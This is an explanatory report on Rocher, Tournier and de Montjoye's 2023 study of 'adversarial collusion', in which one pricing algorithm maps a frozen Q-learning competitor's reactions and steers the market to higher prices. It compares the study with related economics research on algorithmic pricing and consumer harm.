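# Adversarial collusion: Rocher, Tournier and de Montjoye on how one pricing algorithm can manipulate another

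## What did the paper ask, and how does its simulated market work?

A pricing algorithm is software that sets a seller's price automatically, often in response to competitors' prices. Hotels and airlines have used such programs for decades, and online marketplaces brought them to ordinary retail. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2015 sample of over 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon, in which more than a third of the vendors had automated their pricing. When such programs compete, prices may settle above the competitive level even though nobody has communicated or agreed on anything. Economists call this tacit collusion, and it is hard to address under competition law, which mostly targets agreements.

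In adversarial collusion, one seller brings about high prices alone by manipulating another seller's algorithm. Rocher, Tournier and de Montjoye (2023) introduced the term in *Adversarial Competition and Collusion in Algorithmic Markets*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Luc Rocher, the lead author, was at the Oxford Internet Institute at the University of Oxford. Arnaud Tournier and Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye were at Imperial College London, in its Department of Computing and Data Science Institute.

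Earlier simulations mostly paired identical algorithms, as happens when competing sellers buy their software from the same supplier, to see whether high prices would emerge on their own. Rocher and colleagues asked what one seller, the attacker, could achieve by deliberately manipulating a competitor's pricing algorithm, starting with no knowledge of that software. They took the idea from adversarial machine learning, the study of how to fool learning systems, where researchers have used stickers on road signs to steer autonomous cars off the road. In their simulated market, the attacker can either take the competitor's profit or raise both sellers' profits.

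In a 2015 theoretical paper, the economist Bruno Salcedo argued that pricing algorithms would inevitably reach a collusive outcome. His result requires each algorithm to "decode" the others from time to time while they stay unchanged, so Calvano and colleagues doubted its practical relevance. Klein (2018), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, added that such decoding might itself count as illegal communication. The attacker in the 2023 paper changes its own price, watches the competitor's public price and records its own profit, without needing access to anyone's code.

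### The repeated price game

Two sellers offer the same good, round after round. (The paper has a three-seller version as well.) At the start of a round both see the pair of prices now on the market. Each then picks a new price by its own private rule, buyers respond, and each seller $i$ earns

$$r_i = q_i(p)\,(p_i - c_i),$$

where $p_i$ is its price, $c_i$ its cost per unit and $q_i(p)$ its sales, which depend on both prices. Rocher and colleagues set costs to zero, so profit is simply price times sales, and a price of 0 means selling at cost.

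Prices run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.04. Counting both endpoints, that gives 26 prices, but the experiments use 25 for each seller, which makes 625 possible pairs. Neither seller knows the demand rule in advance. Demand is symmetric, so if the sellers swap prices they swap sales. It also involves no chance, so the same pair of prices always produces the same sales. The market has no brands, stock shortages or busy weekends.

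What buyers do with the two prices depends on the demand rule, and the paper uses three.

Under strict winner-take-all demand the cheapest seller serves the whole market, and sellers who tie split it. If $n_{\min}$ is the number of sellers at the lowest price, each of them sells

$$q_i = \frac{1}{n_{\min}}$$

and everyone else sells nothing. Total demand stays at 1 whatever the price. Rocher and colleagues compare this to prescription drugs, which people buy regardless, from whoever is cheapest.

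Linear winner-take-all demand keeps the contest but lets buyers drop out as the price rises:

$$q_i = \frac{1-p_i}{n_{\min}}$$

for the cheapest seller or sellers, and again zero for the rest. Their example here is online access to scientific articles.

Logit demand is gentler. A cheaper seller gains share but does not get everything, as with hotel rooms in a city, where guests also care about things other than price:

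$$q_i = \frac{e^{(a-p_i)/\mu}}{e^{(a-p_1)/\mu}+e^{(a-p_2)/\mu}+e^{a_0/\mu}}$$

The quality of the good is $a$, and $a_0$ is the appeal of the outside option, buying from neither seller. The spread $\mu$ sets how weakly buyers respond to price. As $\mu$ approaches zero, the goods become perfect substitutes.

One illustration in the paper has prices of 0.50 and 0.60 in the logit market, with profits of about 0.28 and 0.22. The supplement lists quality $a = 2$ and spread $\mu = 1/4$, "the same parameters as set by Calvano et al.", but with zero cost those values give profits of 0.30 and 0.24. In Calvano and colleagues' market, each unit costs 1 to produce, so quality minus cost is 1. The printed profits fit only if that difference is also 1 here, with a spread of 0.25 and an outside option of 0. The seller at 0.50 then has a weight of $e^{0.5/0.25} = 7.39$, the seller at 0.60 has $e^{0.4/0.25}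 = 4.95$, and the outside option has 1. Sales are 7.39/13.34 = 0.554 and 4.95/13.34 = 0.371, and multiplying by the prices gives profits of 0.277 and 0.223.

The same formula gives the two benchmarks for judging any profit in this market. Rocher and colleagues do not state them as numbers, so the figures that follow were calculated for this report.

The lower benchmark is the one-shot equilibrium price, at which neither seller could earn more by changing its own price if they competed only once. A seller who raises its price slightly loses sales at the rate $q(1-q)/\mu$, so its profit peaks where $p = \mu/(1-q)$. When both sellers meet this condition, the price is about 0.47 and each earns about 0.223. The upper benchmark is the joint-monopoly price, which a single owner of both sellers would choose. Because the two prices rise together, each seller loses fewer customers, and the condition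 becomes $p = \mu/(1-2q)$. The price is then about 0.925 and each seller earns about 0.337. Around 6 percent of buyers go without the good at the lower price and 27 percent at the higher one. These prices agree with the margins Calvano and colleagues report, which are about 47 percent over cost in the one-shot equilibrium and roughly twice that under full collusion.

Price competition is stronger in winner-take-all markets because a seller who undercuts by one price step gets every customer. In a one-shot game, this drives the price down to cost or a step or so above it.

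| Demand rule | One-shot price | Profit each | Joint-monopoly price | Profit each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict winner-take-all | near 0 | near 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Linear winner-take-all | near 0 | near 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Logit | 0.47 | 0.223 | 0.925 | 0.337 |

Prices or profits above the one-shot level are called supra-competitive. The term doesn't specify how the sellers reached that level. Calvano and colleagues reserve the term "collusion" for cases where a scheme of rewards and punishments makes it unprofitable to cut the price, which excludes high prices that come from bad learning.

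### Q-learning and self-play

The competitor in the experiments always uses Q-learning, a method by which a program learns, by trial and error, a table of the long-run value of each action in each situation. Here a situation is a pair of current prices and an action is the seller's next price. With 625 pairs and 25 possible next prices, the table has 15,625 cells. After each round the program updates one of them. In the standard form that Calvano and colleagues give, the rule is

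$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big].$$

The program was in situation $s$, chose price $a$, earned profit $\pi$ and arrived in situation $s'$. The bracket is its new estimate of the value of that choice, which is the profit just earned plus the value of the best move available next, discounted by $\delta$ because it comes later. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the old entry moves towards the new estimate. Suppose the old entry is 4.00, the profit is 0.28 and the best entry for the next situation is 4.40. With $\alpha = 0.15$ and $\delta = 0.95$, the new entry is 0.85 × 4.00 + 0.15 × (0.28 + 0.95 × 4.40), or about 4.07.

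Most of the time the program sets the price with the highest entry, but with some probability it picks one at random, because it can only estimate the value of prices it has tried. This probability usually shrinks during training.

A single Q-learner in an unchanging environment will, under mild conditions, find the best policy. Self-play, which means training an algorithm against another of the same kind, removes that guarantee because each algorithm's environment changes as the other revises its table. Researchers can only find out whether the two settle, and on what, by running the simulation.

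Rocher and colleagues train each competitor in this way, then discard its training partner and freeze its table. The competitor is then stationary, meaning that it no longer learns and always responds to the same market prices with the same next price. This frozen competitor is then placed in the market with the attacker.

### The three competitor algorithms

The paper borrows its competitors from three earlier studies and names them TES, KLN and CAL. The settings are these:

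| Algorithm | Demand rule | Discount δ | Learning rate α | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TES | Strict winner-take-all | 0.90 | 0.1, falling over time | 20,000 |
| KLN | Linear winner-take-all | 0.95 | 0.30 | 10 million |
| CAL | Logit | 0.95 | 0.15 | up to 1 million |

TES goes back to *Pricing in Agent Economies Using Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (Tesauro and Kephart, 2002), which tested two competing Q-learning sellers in three model economies. Both sellers settled on stable policies, at least when future profits counted for little. Profits were higher than with simpler programs that looked only a step or so ahead. Q-learning also weakened or ended the cyclic price wars in which sellers undercut each other until one raises its price sharply.

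TES gets very little training in the 2023 paper. Its 20,000 steps average about 1.3 updates for each of the table's 15,625 cells, and each update closes at most a tenth of the gap between a cell's current value and its new estimate. The table starts out filled with immediate profits and probably stays close to them on these settings, which would make TES a rather short-sighted opponent.

KLN comes from Klein's study, in which the sellers take turns changing their prices and each reacts only to the other's current price. With a coarse grid of six price intervals and 500,000 periods of learning, 667 of 1,000 runs ended in a collusive equilibrium, 241 of them at the full joint-monopoly profit. When Klein forced one program to cut its price, a short price war followed and left that program worse off than if it had kept its price unchanged. With 24 intervals, almost no run reached an equilibrium.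 Prices mostly cycled, and the same seller always bore the cost of raising them again while the other benefited without sharing that cost. Average profits still stayed above Klein's competitive benchmark. That benchmark is stricter than the one-shot equilibrium because sellers who take turns can compete hard and still earn a profit, about 0.061 each on the coarse grid and rising towards 0.083 as the grid gets finer.

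Rocher and colleagues use 25 steps, so their KLN is comparable to Klein's runs on the finer grid, where the programs seldom learned best replies to each other. However, it trains for far longer than his 500,000 periods. They describe a market in which both sellers move at once, and they do not explain how an algorithm designed for alternate moves fits into it.

CAL is the best known of the three. Calvano and colleagues let pairs of Q-learners compete in the logit market, with 15 possible prices and a memory of one round, and ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings. The programs' profits covered between 70 and 90 percent of the distance from the one-shot profit to the joint-monopoly profit. At 85 percent, the figure for the main experiment, each seller would earn about 0.32 on the scale used here. When one program was forced to cut its price, the other punished it by cutting its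 own, and the two then climbed back to the old level, in most cases within five to seven rounds. The initial cut was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases. Programs that had no memory, or that gave no weight to future profits, priced close to the competitive level. Other researchers have since disputed how much can be learned about real collusion from such Q-learning results, as Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025) recount in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*.

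Two other results in the same study bear on the 2023 paper. When Calvano and colleagues separated trained pairs and matched each program with a stranger, the profit gain fell from 85 to about 20 percent, then rose again as the programs kept learning. Because coordination depended mostly on the particular pair, they listed contests between different kinds of algorithm among the questions still to study. They also calculated that a trained program could usually gain less than half a percent by switching to the best possible reply to its partner. They concluded that there is "very little scope for exploiting the algorithms", however clever the opponent.

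The attack on CAL still works, and differences in training may explain why. Calvano and colleagues let a session run until neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds, up to a maximum of one billion. Rocher and colleagues stop after one million rounds, when CAL still picks a random price about 2 percent of the time. They also raise the number of prices from 15 to 25, which makes the table more than four times as large, but keep the original schedule of random exploration. By Calvano and colleagues' formula, the random visits to each cell drop from about 20 to about 5, and they regarded 4 as barely enough for decent learning.

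## How can one seller learn a competitor's algorithm and use it to raise prices?

The attacker first sells at many different prices and records how the competitor responds. Because the competitor's pricing rule doesn't change, the attacker needs to see its response to each pair of prices only once. The attacker then works out which repeating sequence of prices earns it the most profit, moves the market to that sequence and keeps it there.

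### An example with three prices

Suppose two sellers, an attacker and a competitor, have no costs and can each charge 1, 2 or 3. Each round has one sale, which goes to the cheaper seller or is split equally if they tie. The competitor's algorithm charges 1 if the attacker last charged 1, and 3 if the attacker last charged 2 or 3, but the attacker doesn't know this rule.

Both sellers start at a price of 1. The attacker can fill in this table by changing its own price five times, which takes the market through six price pairs.

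| Competitor's price | Attacker's price | Competitor's profit | Attacker's profit | Competitor's next price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

The remaining three pairs never come up, because the competitor never charges 2.

The attacker can now plan ahead. If it always charges 2, the competitor stays at 3, and the attacker earns 2 a round while the competitor earns nothing. If it always charges 3, each earns 1.5 a round. Alternating between 2 and 3 would earn the attacker an average of 1.75. If it always charged 1, the competitor would drop to 1 as well, and each would earn 0.5.

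Charging 2 for ever is what Rocher and colleagues call adversarial competition, in which the attacker maximises its own profit. Charging 3 for ever, which raises both sellers' profits, is adversarial collusion. Customers pay more than before in both cases.

When both sellers are at price 1, the competitor's next price is 1 whatever the attacker does, so an attacker that raises its price sells nothing in that round and earns 0 instead of 0.5. In the following round, the competitor charges 3 and the attacker earns 2 or 1.5. A seller that looked only one round ahead would keep its price at 1.

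### Recording the competitor's reactions

The market in the experiments has 625 price pairs, and the competitor's answer can depend on both prices. The attacker stores what it learns in a characteristic graph. Each point is a pair of prices $(p_1, p_2)$, with the competitor's price first, and the arrows have the form

$$(p_1, p_2) \rightarrow (g(p_1, p_2),\; p_2'),$$

where $g(p_1, p_2)$ is the competitor's answer and $p_2'$ is any price the attacker might choose next. Every point has 25 outgoing arrows, one for each of those choices. They all share the same answer from the competitor, so a single visit to a pair is enough to draw all 25.

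At first the attacker picks untried prices at random, since almost every move leads to a new pair. Later it often lands on a pair from which it has already tried every price. It then uses a breadth-first search, which checks all pairs one move away, then two moves away, and so on, to find the nearest untested pair and takes the shortest path there. The phase ends when the attacker can't reach any more untested pairs, which took fewer than 1,800 rounds against each of the three algorithms. Rocher and colleagues found that the resulting profits equaled those of an attacker that knew the competitor's whole strategy from the start.

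The attacker also needs to estimate the competitor's profit, which it cannot observe. It does this by assuming that both sellers have the same costs and that demand is symmetric. In the logit market, for example, the attacker earns about 0.22 when it charges 0.60 and the competitor charges 0.50, so it infers that the competitor would earn about 0.22 if the prices were swapped. Both assumptions hold exactly in the simulation.

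Lamba and Zhuk (2022) had already described this kind of probing in *Pricing with algorithms*, which models two sellers whose algorithms respond only to each other's current price. With $K$ possible prices, a seller needs at most $K$ price changes to learn the other's algorithm completely, and it can then choose a few opening prices to steer the market to the outcome it wants. If the algorithms react quickly, learning costs the seller almost nothing. The attacker in the 2023 paper has more to learn because a Q-learner's next price also depends on its own last price.

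### Finding the best repeating sequence

There are only finitely many price pairs, so an attacker with a fixed plan will sooner or later bring the market back to a pair it has visited before. From then on the prices repeat. In the long run, only the average profit over this cycle matters. For a cycle $C$ with $|C|$ price pairs, the two goals are

$$f_{\text{comp}}(C) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{v \in C} r_2(v), \qquad f_{\text{coll}}(C) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{v \in C} \frac{\hat r_1(v) + r_2(v)}{2},$$

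where $r_2(v)$ is the attacker's profit at the price pair $v$ and $\hat r_1(v)$ is its estimate of the competitor's. The first formula is the goal of adversarial competition and the second that of adversarial collusion.

Trying every cycle would take far too long. Karp (1978) found an efficient way to compute the lowest average around any cycle in a graph, and the same method finds the highest. Let $n$ be the number of points, and let $H_k(v)$ be the largest total payoff on any route of exactly $k$ moves from a fixed starting point to $v$. The best average is

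$$\max_v \; \min_{0 \le k < n} \; \frac{H_n(v) - H_k(v)}{n-k}.$$

A route of $n$ moves passes through $n+1$ points, so it must visit some point twice and therefore contains a cycle. Subtracting the payoff of a shorter route to the same end point removes the payoff earned on the way to the cycle and leaves the payoff of the extra moves. In the three-price example, the best six-move route from (1, 1) to (3, 2) earns 10 and the best two-move route earns 2. The four extra moves therefore earn 8, or 2 per round, which is the profit from charging 2 for ever. For the graph with 625 points and 15,625 arrows, the method needs on the order of ten million elementary steps, which is a small number for a computer.

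Once the attacker knows the best cycle, it takes the shortest path there from the market's current state. It ignores losses along the way because a few bad rounds do not affect average profit over an unlimited future. A Q-learner, however, discounts later profits, so it gives early losses more weight.

### Profits against the three algorithms

Rocher and colleagues ran the attack from each of the 625 possible starting pairs. They discarded the first 100 rounds and averaged profits over the next 1,000, so the figures exclude any profit lost while exploring and moving to the cycle. Each cell below gives the competitor's profit and then the attacker's. In the self-play column, a second copy of the competitor's algorithm replaces the attacker.

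| Competitor | Self-play | Adversarial competition | Adversarial collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| TES | 0.002 / 0.003 | 0.000 / 0.600 | 0.300 / 0.300 |
| KLN | 0.091 / 0.091 | 0.000 / 0.243 | 0.091 / 0.091 |
| CAL | 0.278 / 0.233 | 0.229 / 0.363 | 0.255 / 0.255 |

Adversarial competition works against all three algorithms. In the two winner-take-all markets, the attacker gets every customer and the competitor gets none. In Rocher and colleagues' price example for TES, converted back to the scale from 0 to 1, the competitor charges 0.80 and the attacker charges 0.60. The attacker presumably doesn't charge more because the competitor would then have responded with a price less favorable to the attacker. Against KLN, the attacker's profit of 0.243 is close to the monopoly maximum of 0.25. CAL does better than the other two because logit demand always leaves the higher-priced seller some customers.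 CAL still earns slightly more than the one-shot profit of 0.223, while the attacker earns more than the 0.337 that each seller would get in a joint monopoly.

The gain from adversarial collusion depends on the baseline. Rocher and colleagues start their market at the one-shot equilibrium, and both sellers earn more than they would there in all three cases. Compared with self-play, where two copies of the same algorithm compete, the attack has a large effect only with TES, where profits rise from almost nothing to 0.300. KLN and the attacker earn exactly what two copies of KLN earn. CAL earns about 8 percent less than in self-play, and the two sellers' combined profit barely changes. That combined profit is only about 28 percent of the way from the one-shot level to the joint monopoly level, compared with 85 percent in Calvano and colleagues' main experiment.

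A later study confirms that frozen Q-learners can be exploited. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners in Calvano and colleagues' market with the original 15 prices. They then froze both programs in each pair and calculated the best possible plan against each one, which earned on average 17.5 percent more than the program's actual partner did. A single price cut followed by a return to the old policy was unprofitable in 92 percent of pairs, so the gain came from plans that took the other program's later reactions into account, which the attacker's search is designed to find.

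Calvano and colleagues' test found almost nothing to gain from a better reply, but Lopes de Moraes and De Losso read that test as covering only single price changes at points the pair normally visits. When they retrained five pairs under Calvano and colleagues' stricter stopping rule, the best plan still gained 10.4 percent, so longer training would probably not have made CAL safe. The Q-table is reliable only around the prices the two programs settled on, and an attacker can move the market to other prices, where its entries rest on few visits or none.

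### A missing condition in the collusive goal

The formula for adversarial collusion does not fit the published results. It averages the two sellers' profits, regardless of how they are divided. By that measure, the exploitative sequence scores higher than the collusive one against both KLN (0.122 to 0.091) and CAL (0.296 to 0.255), so a search that maximised the formula as printed would have selected the exploitative sequence in both cases. Against TES the two sequences tie at 0.300, because under strict winner-take-all demand an equal split of the market leaves total profit unchanged.

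The two-seller search probably also required both sellers to earn equal profits at every price pair it accepted. The main text does not state this condition. It is inferred from the supplement, where Rocher and colleagues write that they "relax the guarantee of equal profits at each step" when they extend the attack to three sellers. The condition would also explain the perfectly equal profits in the last column.

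If the inference is right, the attacker has much less freedom than the formula implies. In a winner-take-all market, two sellers can earn the same positive profit only by charging the same price, so the attacker would have to predict the competitor's next price and match it in every round. It could choose which sequence of matching prices to enter but could not change it afterwards. This may be why the attack on KLN earns no more than self-play. Two sellers who both charge 0.24 earn 0.24 × 0.76 / 2, or 0.091 each, and two copies of KLN seem to reach that outcome without an attacker.

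### The retraining argument

The attacker earns more from adversarial competition than from collusion in every row of the table. Rocher and colleagues argue that the attacker still has a reason to collude, because a competitor whose profits collapse will revise its algorithm or switch it off. An attacker that keeps the competitor satisfied with its profits can continue for longer.

Rocher, Tournier and de Montjoye tested part of this argument with an arms race between the two sellers. After the first attack, the competitor retrains fully against the attacker's new policy. The attacker then explores and attacks again, and the two keep alternating until they have taken ten turns after the first attack. The bar labels in the supplement's charts seem to swap the two sellers, because the first pair of values matches the main results only if the labels are reversed.

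In an arms race against TES, the attacker earns 0.60 after its first attack, 0.05 once TES has retrained and 0.38 after attacking again. From the third turn on, both sellers earn about zero. Permanent collusion would have been better, with each seller earning 0.300.

KLN and the attacker take turns winning the whole market, with all the profit going to whichever adapted last. The attacker's profit in its winning rounds is about 0.24 at first but only 0.10 and 0.08 in its last two attacks. KLN's falls from 0.25 to 0.13 and then recovers to 0.18.

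With CAL, the advantage also alternates, at least until the last two turns, but neither seller's profit ever falls to zero. After its first retraining, CAL earns 0.36 and the attacker still earns 0.32. Their combined profit is about what a joint monopoly would earn, and each seller earns more than under adversarial collusion. Combined profit then falls as low as 0.31 before ending at 0.65, above the 0.59 after the first attack. Rocher and colleagues write that profits "slowly decrease overall", which describes TES and KLN better than CAL.

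Rocher and colleagues do not report average profits for the arms race, but the bars can be used to estimate them roughly. Over the first attack and the ten turns, the attacker averages about 0.10 and KLN about 0.09, compared with 0.091 each under collusion. In the CAL market, both average about 0.26, compared with 0.255 under collusion. These averages weight every turn equally and leave out profits during exploration and retraining, which could be low. On the published numbers, though, TES is the only opponent against which fear of retraining gives the attacker a strong reason to collude.

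Retraining may not bring prices down either. In Lamba and Zhuk's model, both sellers get random opportunities to replace their algorithms, and each takes the other's future revisions into account. In every equilibrium they consider, both sellers earn more than the competitive profit, and at least one earns close to the monopoly profit or more. In the arms race, each seller adapts only to the other's latest policy, which may explain why TES and the attacker end up near zero.

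A competitor that never stops learning may still be vulnerable. Arslantas, Yuceel and Sayin (2024), in *Strategizing against Q-learners*, studied repeated games in which a strategic player knows the Q-learning rule its opponent uses. The player plans its moves to control how the opponent's value estimates change. This requires far more knowledge than the attacker in the 2023 paper starts with.

The attacker can also keep learning. Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025), in *Beyond Human Intervention*, replaced the characteristic graph with a neural network that learns from past market data and new rounds, and relies more on the new rounds when its profits fall. Their program could exploit a stationary competitor or collude with it, though it needed more training steps than the graph method. They then forced the competitor to temporarily lower its price to just above the one-shot level. The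 program cut its own price at once and adapted again when the competitor returned to its old policy, but a temporary price cut is a much milder test than full retraining.

### Keeping the competitor's profit stable

As a third option between exploitation and equal sharing, the attacker can maximise its own profit while keeping the competitor's average profit within 0.04 of what it was before the attack. Karp's method cannot handle this condition, so Rocher and colleagues checked every cycle of fewer than four price pairs.

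Against CAL, the attacker earns 0.360, almost as much as with no condition, and CAL earns 0.242. Against KLN, the attacker earns 0.186 and KLN earns 0.062. The TES result is the same as under adversarial competition because TES had almost no profit to lose. A margin of 0.04 is wide for profits this small, so KLN still counts as stable after losing about a third of its earlier profit.

Rocher and colleagues nevertheless expect equal profits to last longer, because a competitor with a stable profit could notice that the attacker earns much more. To equalize profits with CAL, the attacker would give up 0.105 per round, nearly 30 percent of its profit, and CAL would gain only 0.013. None of the experiments includes a competitor that decides whether to retrain based on its own profit or the attacker's, so they do not show that equal profits would prevent retraining.

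## Would the attack work on other algorithms and in real markets?

The simulated market is about as easy to attack as a market can be, because the competitor is frozen, prices are public, demand is predictable, costs are equal and there are usually only two sellers. Real markets rarely meet all of these conditions, though some matter more than others.

The most important assumption is that the competitor is frozen and always answers the same pair of prices in the same way. Software that also considers stock, the time of day or its own recent sales can answer differently each time, so the attacker could no longer learn its responses by trying each pair once. Rocher and colleagues suggest that an attacker could watch the competitor's prices until they become predictable. If the competitor is still learning, the attacker could instead choose prices that teach it to charge more, a technique known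 as data poisoning, but the researchers did not test this.

Equal costs matter only for adversarial collusion, where the attacker has to estimate the competitor's profit as well as its own, which is all it needs for adversarial competition. Personalised prices would be a bigger obstacle because they would hide the competitor's prices from the attacker, though Rocher and colleagues mention that such prices could also make adversarial collusion harder for auditors to detect.

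Random demand slows the attack. Suppose one customer arrives in each round and buys from the attacker with probability one half. The attacker then needs about 100 rounds at the same prices to estimate that probability with a standard error of 0.05. Repeating every step of the exploration against CAL 100 times would take about 18 months at five minutes a round. An attacker could shorten this a great deal by fitting one demand curve to all its observations.

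### How long exploration takes

Even without noise, the time exploration takes depends on how often the competitor reacts. The table converts the longest explorations that Rocher and colleagues report into calendar time. The last column gives the number of rounds that was always enough to find the best collusive sequence, whatever the starting prices.

| Competitor | Full exploration, at most | At five minutes a round | At one round a day | Best sequence found by |
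|---|---|---|---|---|
| TES | 1,753 rounds | 6.1 days | 4.8 years | 420 rounds |
| KLN | 1,464 rounds | 5.1 days | 4.0 years | 438 rounds |
| CAL | 1,562 rounds | 5.4 days | 4.3 years | 1,451 rounds |

Updating prices every five minutes is realistic for some businesses. Rocher and colleagues cite reports that Uber updates its prices every three to five minutes and that algorithms on Amazon do so hundreds or thousands of times a day. At 30 updates an hour, the longest exploration in the table would take about two and a half days. Q-learners take far longer to train. *Algorithmic Collusion*, a paper on pricing with deep learning, puts the average training time in Calvano and colleagues' study at 850,000 rounds, or more than three years at the same rate.

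An attacker could also stop exploring early. Halfway through the exploration, the median attacker had found the best sequence against TES and KLN, but had reached only 39 percent of the best profit against CAL. An attacker can't tell at that point whether a better sequence remains. Rocher and colleagues leave a stopping rule to later work, and suggest exploring when demand is low, for example at night, to limit the losses.

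Whether those losses are worth bearing depends on how much the attacker values later profits. CAL discounts profits by 5 percent per round. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) calculate in *Artificial Collusion* that, at this rate, everything after the first 165 rounds adds less than 0.1 percent to total profits in Calvano and colleagues' market. An attacker that discounted profits at this rate would therefore never explore for 1,562 rounds. But 5 percent is an extreme discount when a round lasts a few minutes or even a day. For daily price changes, den Boer and colleagues consider a discount factor of 0.9999 reasonable, which corresponds to an annual interest rate of 3.7 percent. A profit earned after 1,562 days would then still be worth 86 percent of the same profit today.

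### Three sellers

With a third seller in the market, the attacker has to map two competitors. The number of price combinations grows from 625 to 15,625, and the number of arrows in the graph from 15,625 to 390,625. Karp's method then needs about six billion steps instead of ten million, but a computer can still manage that. The time needed to explore the market is the tighter limit. Visiting every combination just once would take 54 days at five minutes a round and almost 43 years at one round a day, though the competitors' own rules may put many combinations out of reach.

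Few combinations of three prices give all the sellers equal profits, so Rocher and colleagues allowed profits to differ by up to 0.02 and assigned a value of zero to any round with a larger gap. Each cell below lists the attacker's profit last.

| Two competitors | Adversarial competition | Adversarial collusion |
|---|---|---|
| TES | 0.007 / 0.007 / 0.280 | 0.025 / 0.044 / 0.020 |
| KLN | 0.000 / 0.000 / 0.238 | 0.060 / 0.060 / 0.064 |
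| CAL | 0.132 / 0.167 / 0.277 | 0.139 / 0.134 / 0.142 |

With three sellers, adversarial competition still works fairly well, but adversarial collusion does much worse than with two. Against two TES sellers, the attacker earns 0.280 with the competitive attack and 0.020 with the collusive one. If all three sellers charged one price step above cost, each would earn 0.013, so the collusive attack barely raises prices above the lowest profitable level.

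In the logit market, three sellers would each earn about 0.120 in the one-shot equilibrium and 0.250 in a joint monopoly. The collusive attack raises profits only 14 percent of the way from the first figure to the second. The two CAL sellers together earn slightly more when the attacker exploits them (0.299) than when it colludes with them (0.273), so they would have no reason to prefer the collusive attacker. The argument that sharing profits keeps competitors from retraining therefore doesn't work here.

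### What buyers would pay

Rocher and colleagues illustrate the harm to consumers by converting the two-seller results into euros for markets with 100 potential buyers. In the prescription-drug example, a drug costs 1 euro to supply and competition keeps the price at 1 euro. Under adversarial collusion, both sellers charge 16 euros. Under adversarial competition, the attacker serves everyone, also at 16 euros. For online access to scientific articles, which costs nothing to supply, adversarial collusion raises the price from 0 to 6 euros and reduces the number of buyers to 76. Adversarial competition raises the price to 12 euros and reduces the number of buyers to 52.

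The hotel example overstates the harm. A room costs 50 euros to provide, and both hotels charge 83 under adversarial collusion. Two competing hotels would still charge more than 50, because under logit demand each keeps some customers at a higher price. The one-shot equilibrium from the first section, 0.47 on the scale from 0 to 1, is about 74 euros, so collusion adds about 9 euros to the price of a room. Rocher and colleagues instead compare 83 euros with a market in which both hotels charge 50, a difference of 33.

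In this example, the accepted manuscript also reports revenues as profits under adversarial competition. It lists 4,700 euros for the attacker and 2,700 for CAL, which match the revenues from 57 rooms at 82 euros (4,674 euros) and 30 rooms at 91 euros (2,730 euros). After subtracting the cost of the rooms, the attacker earns about 1,820 euros and CAL about 1,230. The collusive profits of 1,400 euros each already have the cost subtracted. As a result, CAL appears to earn almost twice as much when the attacker exploits it as when they collude, but it actually earns less.

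### Pricing software in actual use

Rocher and colleagues argue that the software sellers use is often simpler than Q-learning and therefore also open to manipulation. They cite the Amazon sample from the first section, which covers only best-selling items. They also cite *The Making of a Fly*, a book whose price on Amazon climbed to $23,698,655.93 in 2011. One seller's software kept setting its price at 1.270589 times another's, and the other's software kept raising its price in response. If both keep updating this way, the price rises tenfold in about ten rounds.

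An attacker could exploit this rule by holding its price at the most that buyers will pay. If it charged 20 dollars, the competitor would charge 25.41 and lose most of the sales, so this would be adversarial competition. A rule that copies the other seller's last price suits collusion better, because the attacker only has to raise its own price and wait a round. Rocher and colleagues name both kinds of rule as likely targets but did not test the attack on either.

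Neither example involves Q-learning, which is not known to be widespread in commercial pricing. Den Boer and colleagues doubt that a rational firm would choose it. They had Q-learners compete in Calvano and colleagues' market against Exp3, a simple rule that picks prices at random and shifts the odds towards those that have earned more. With a discount factor of 0.9999, Exp3's profit was 62 percent of the way from the one-shot profit to the joint-monopoly profit, and the Q-learner's was only 26 percent of the way. When two Q-learners competed, each reached 49 percent. Den Boer and colleagues attribute the positive numbers to the range of prices allowed, which lies mostly above the competitive level. With a discount factor of 0.95, the choice of algorithm hardly mattered.

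A Q-learner can lose badly even to an algorithm that isn't designed to manipulate it, such as Exp3, which doesn't use the competitor's price, let alone map its reactions. Den Boer and colleagues also sketch a deliberate exploit, in which a seller mixes cooperation and undercutting in the proportion that keeps a trained Q-learner cooperating. These weaknesses make the 2023 results against Q-learners easier to believe, but they also make an attacker less likely to find a Q-learner to attack. The later journal version of *Artificial Collusion* says competition agencies have no reason yet to be very suspicious of pricing algorithms, except where firms use them to carry out a cartel agreement or write them with collusive intent. The 2023 attacker seems to fall under that exception, since its goal is to raise joint profits.

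Evidence from real markets doesn't settle whether such attacks happen. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) describes a study by Assad and colleagues of German petrol stations, which found that margins rose after both stations in a local duopoly adopted pricing software, but not after only one did. This is consistent with an attack, which needs another algorithm to manipulate, but equally with ordinary tacit collusion. Grondin and colleagues point out that the stations may also have simply acquired better pricing models.

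### Competitors that keep learning

Prices can be high even when the competitor's algorithm keeps learning. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) study a market in which the first seller uses a no-regret algorithm, which in the long run earns almost as much as the best single fixed price would have earned against the same opponent. The second seller then chooses its prices in its own interest. They prove that if the second seller earns at least as much as it would by pricing at random, both sellers earn a constant fraction of the monopoly revenue. The second seller can achieve this by drawing its prices from a fixed distribution regardless of what the first seller does, so it cannot be threatening to punish the first seller.

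A simple example gives an idea of why this works. Let the cheaper seller serve the whole market, with no costs and a highest possible price of 1. The second seller draws its price so that the chance of its being at least $p$ is

$$\Pr(\text{price} \ge p) = \frac{1}{e\,p} \quad \text{for } \tfrac{1}{e} \le p \le 1.$$

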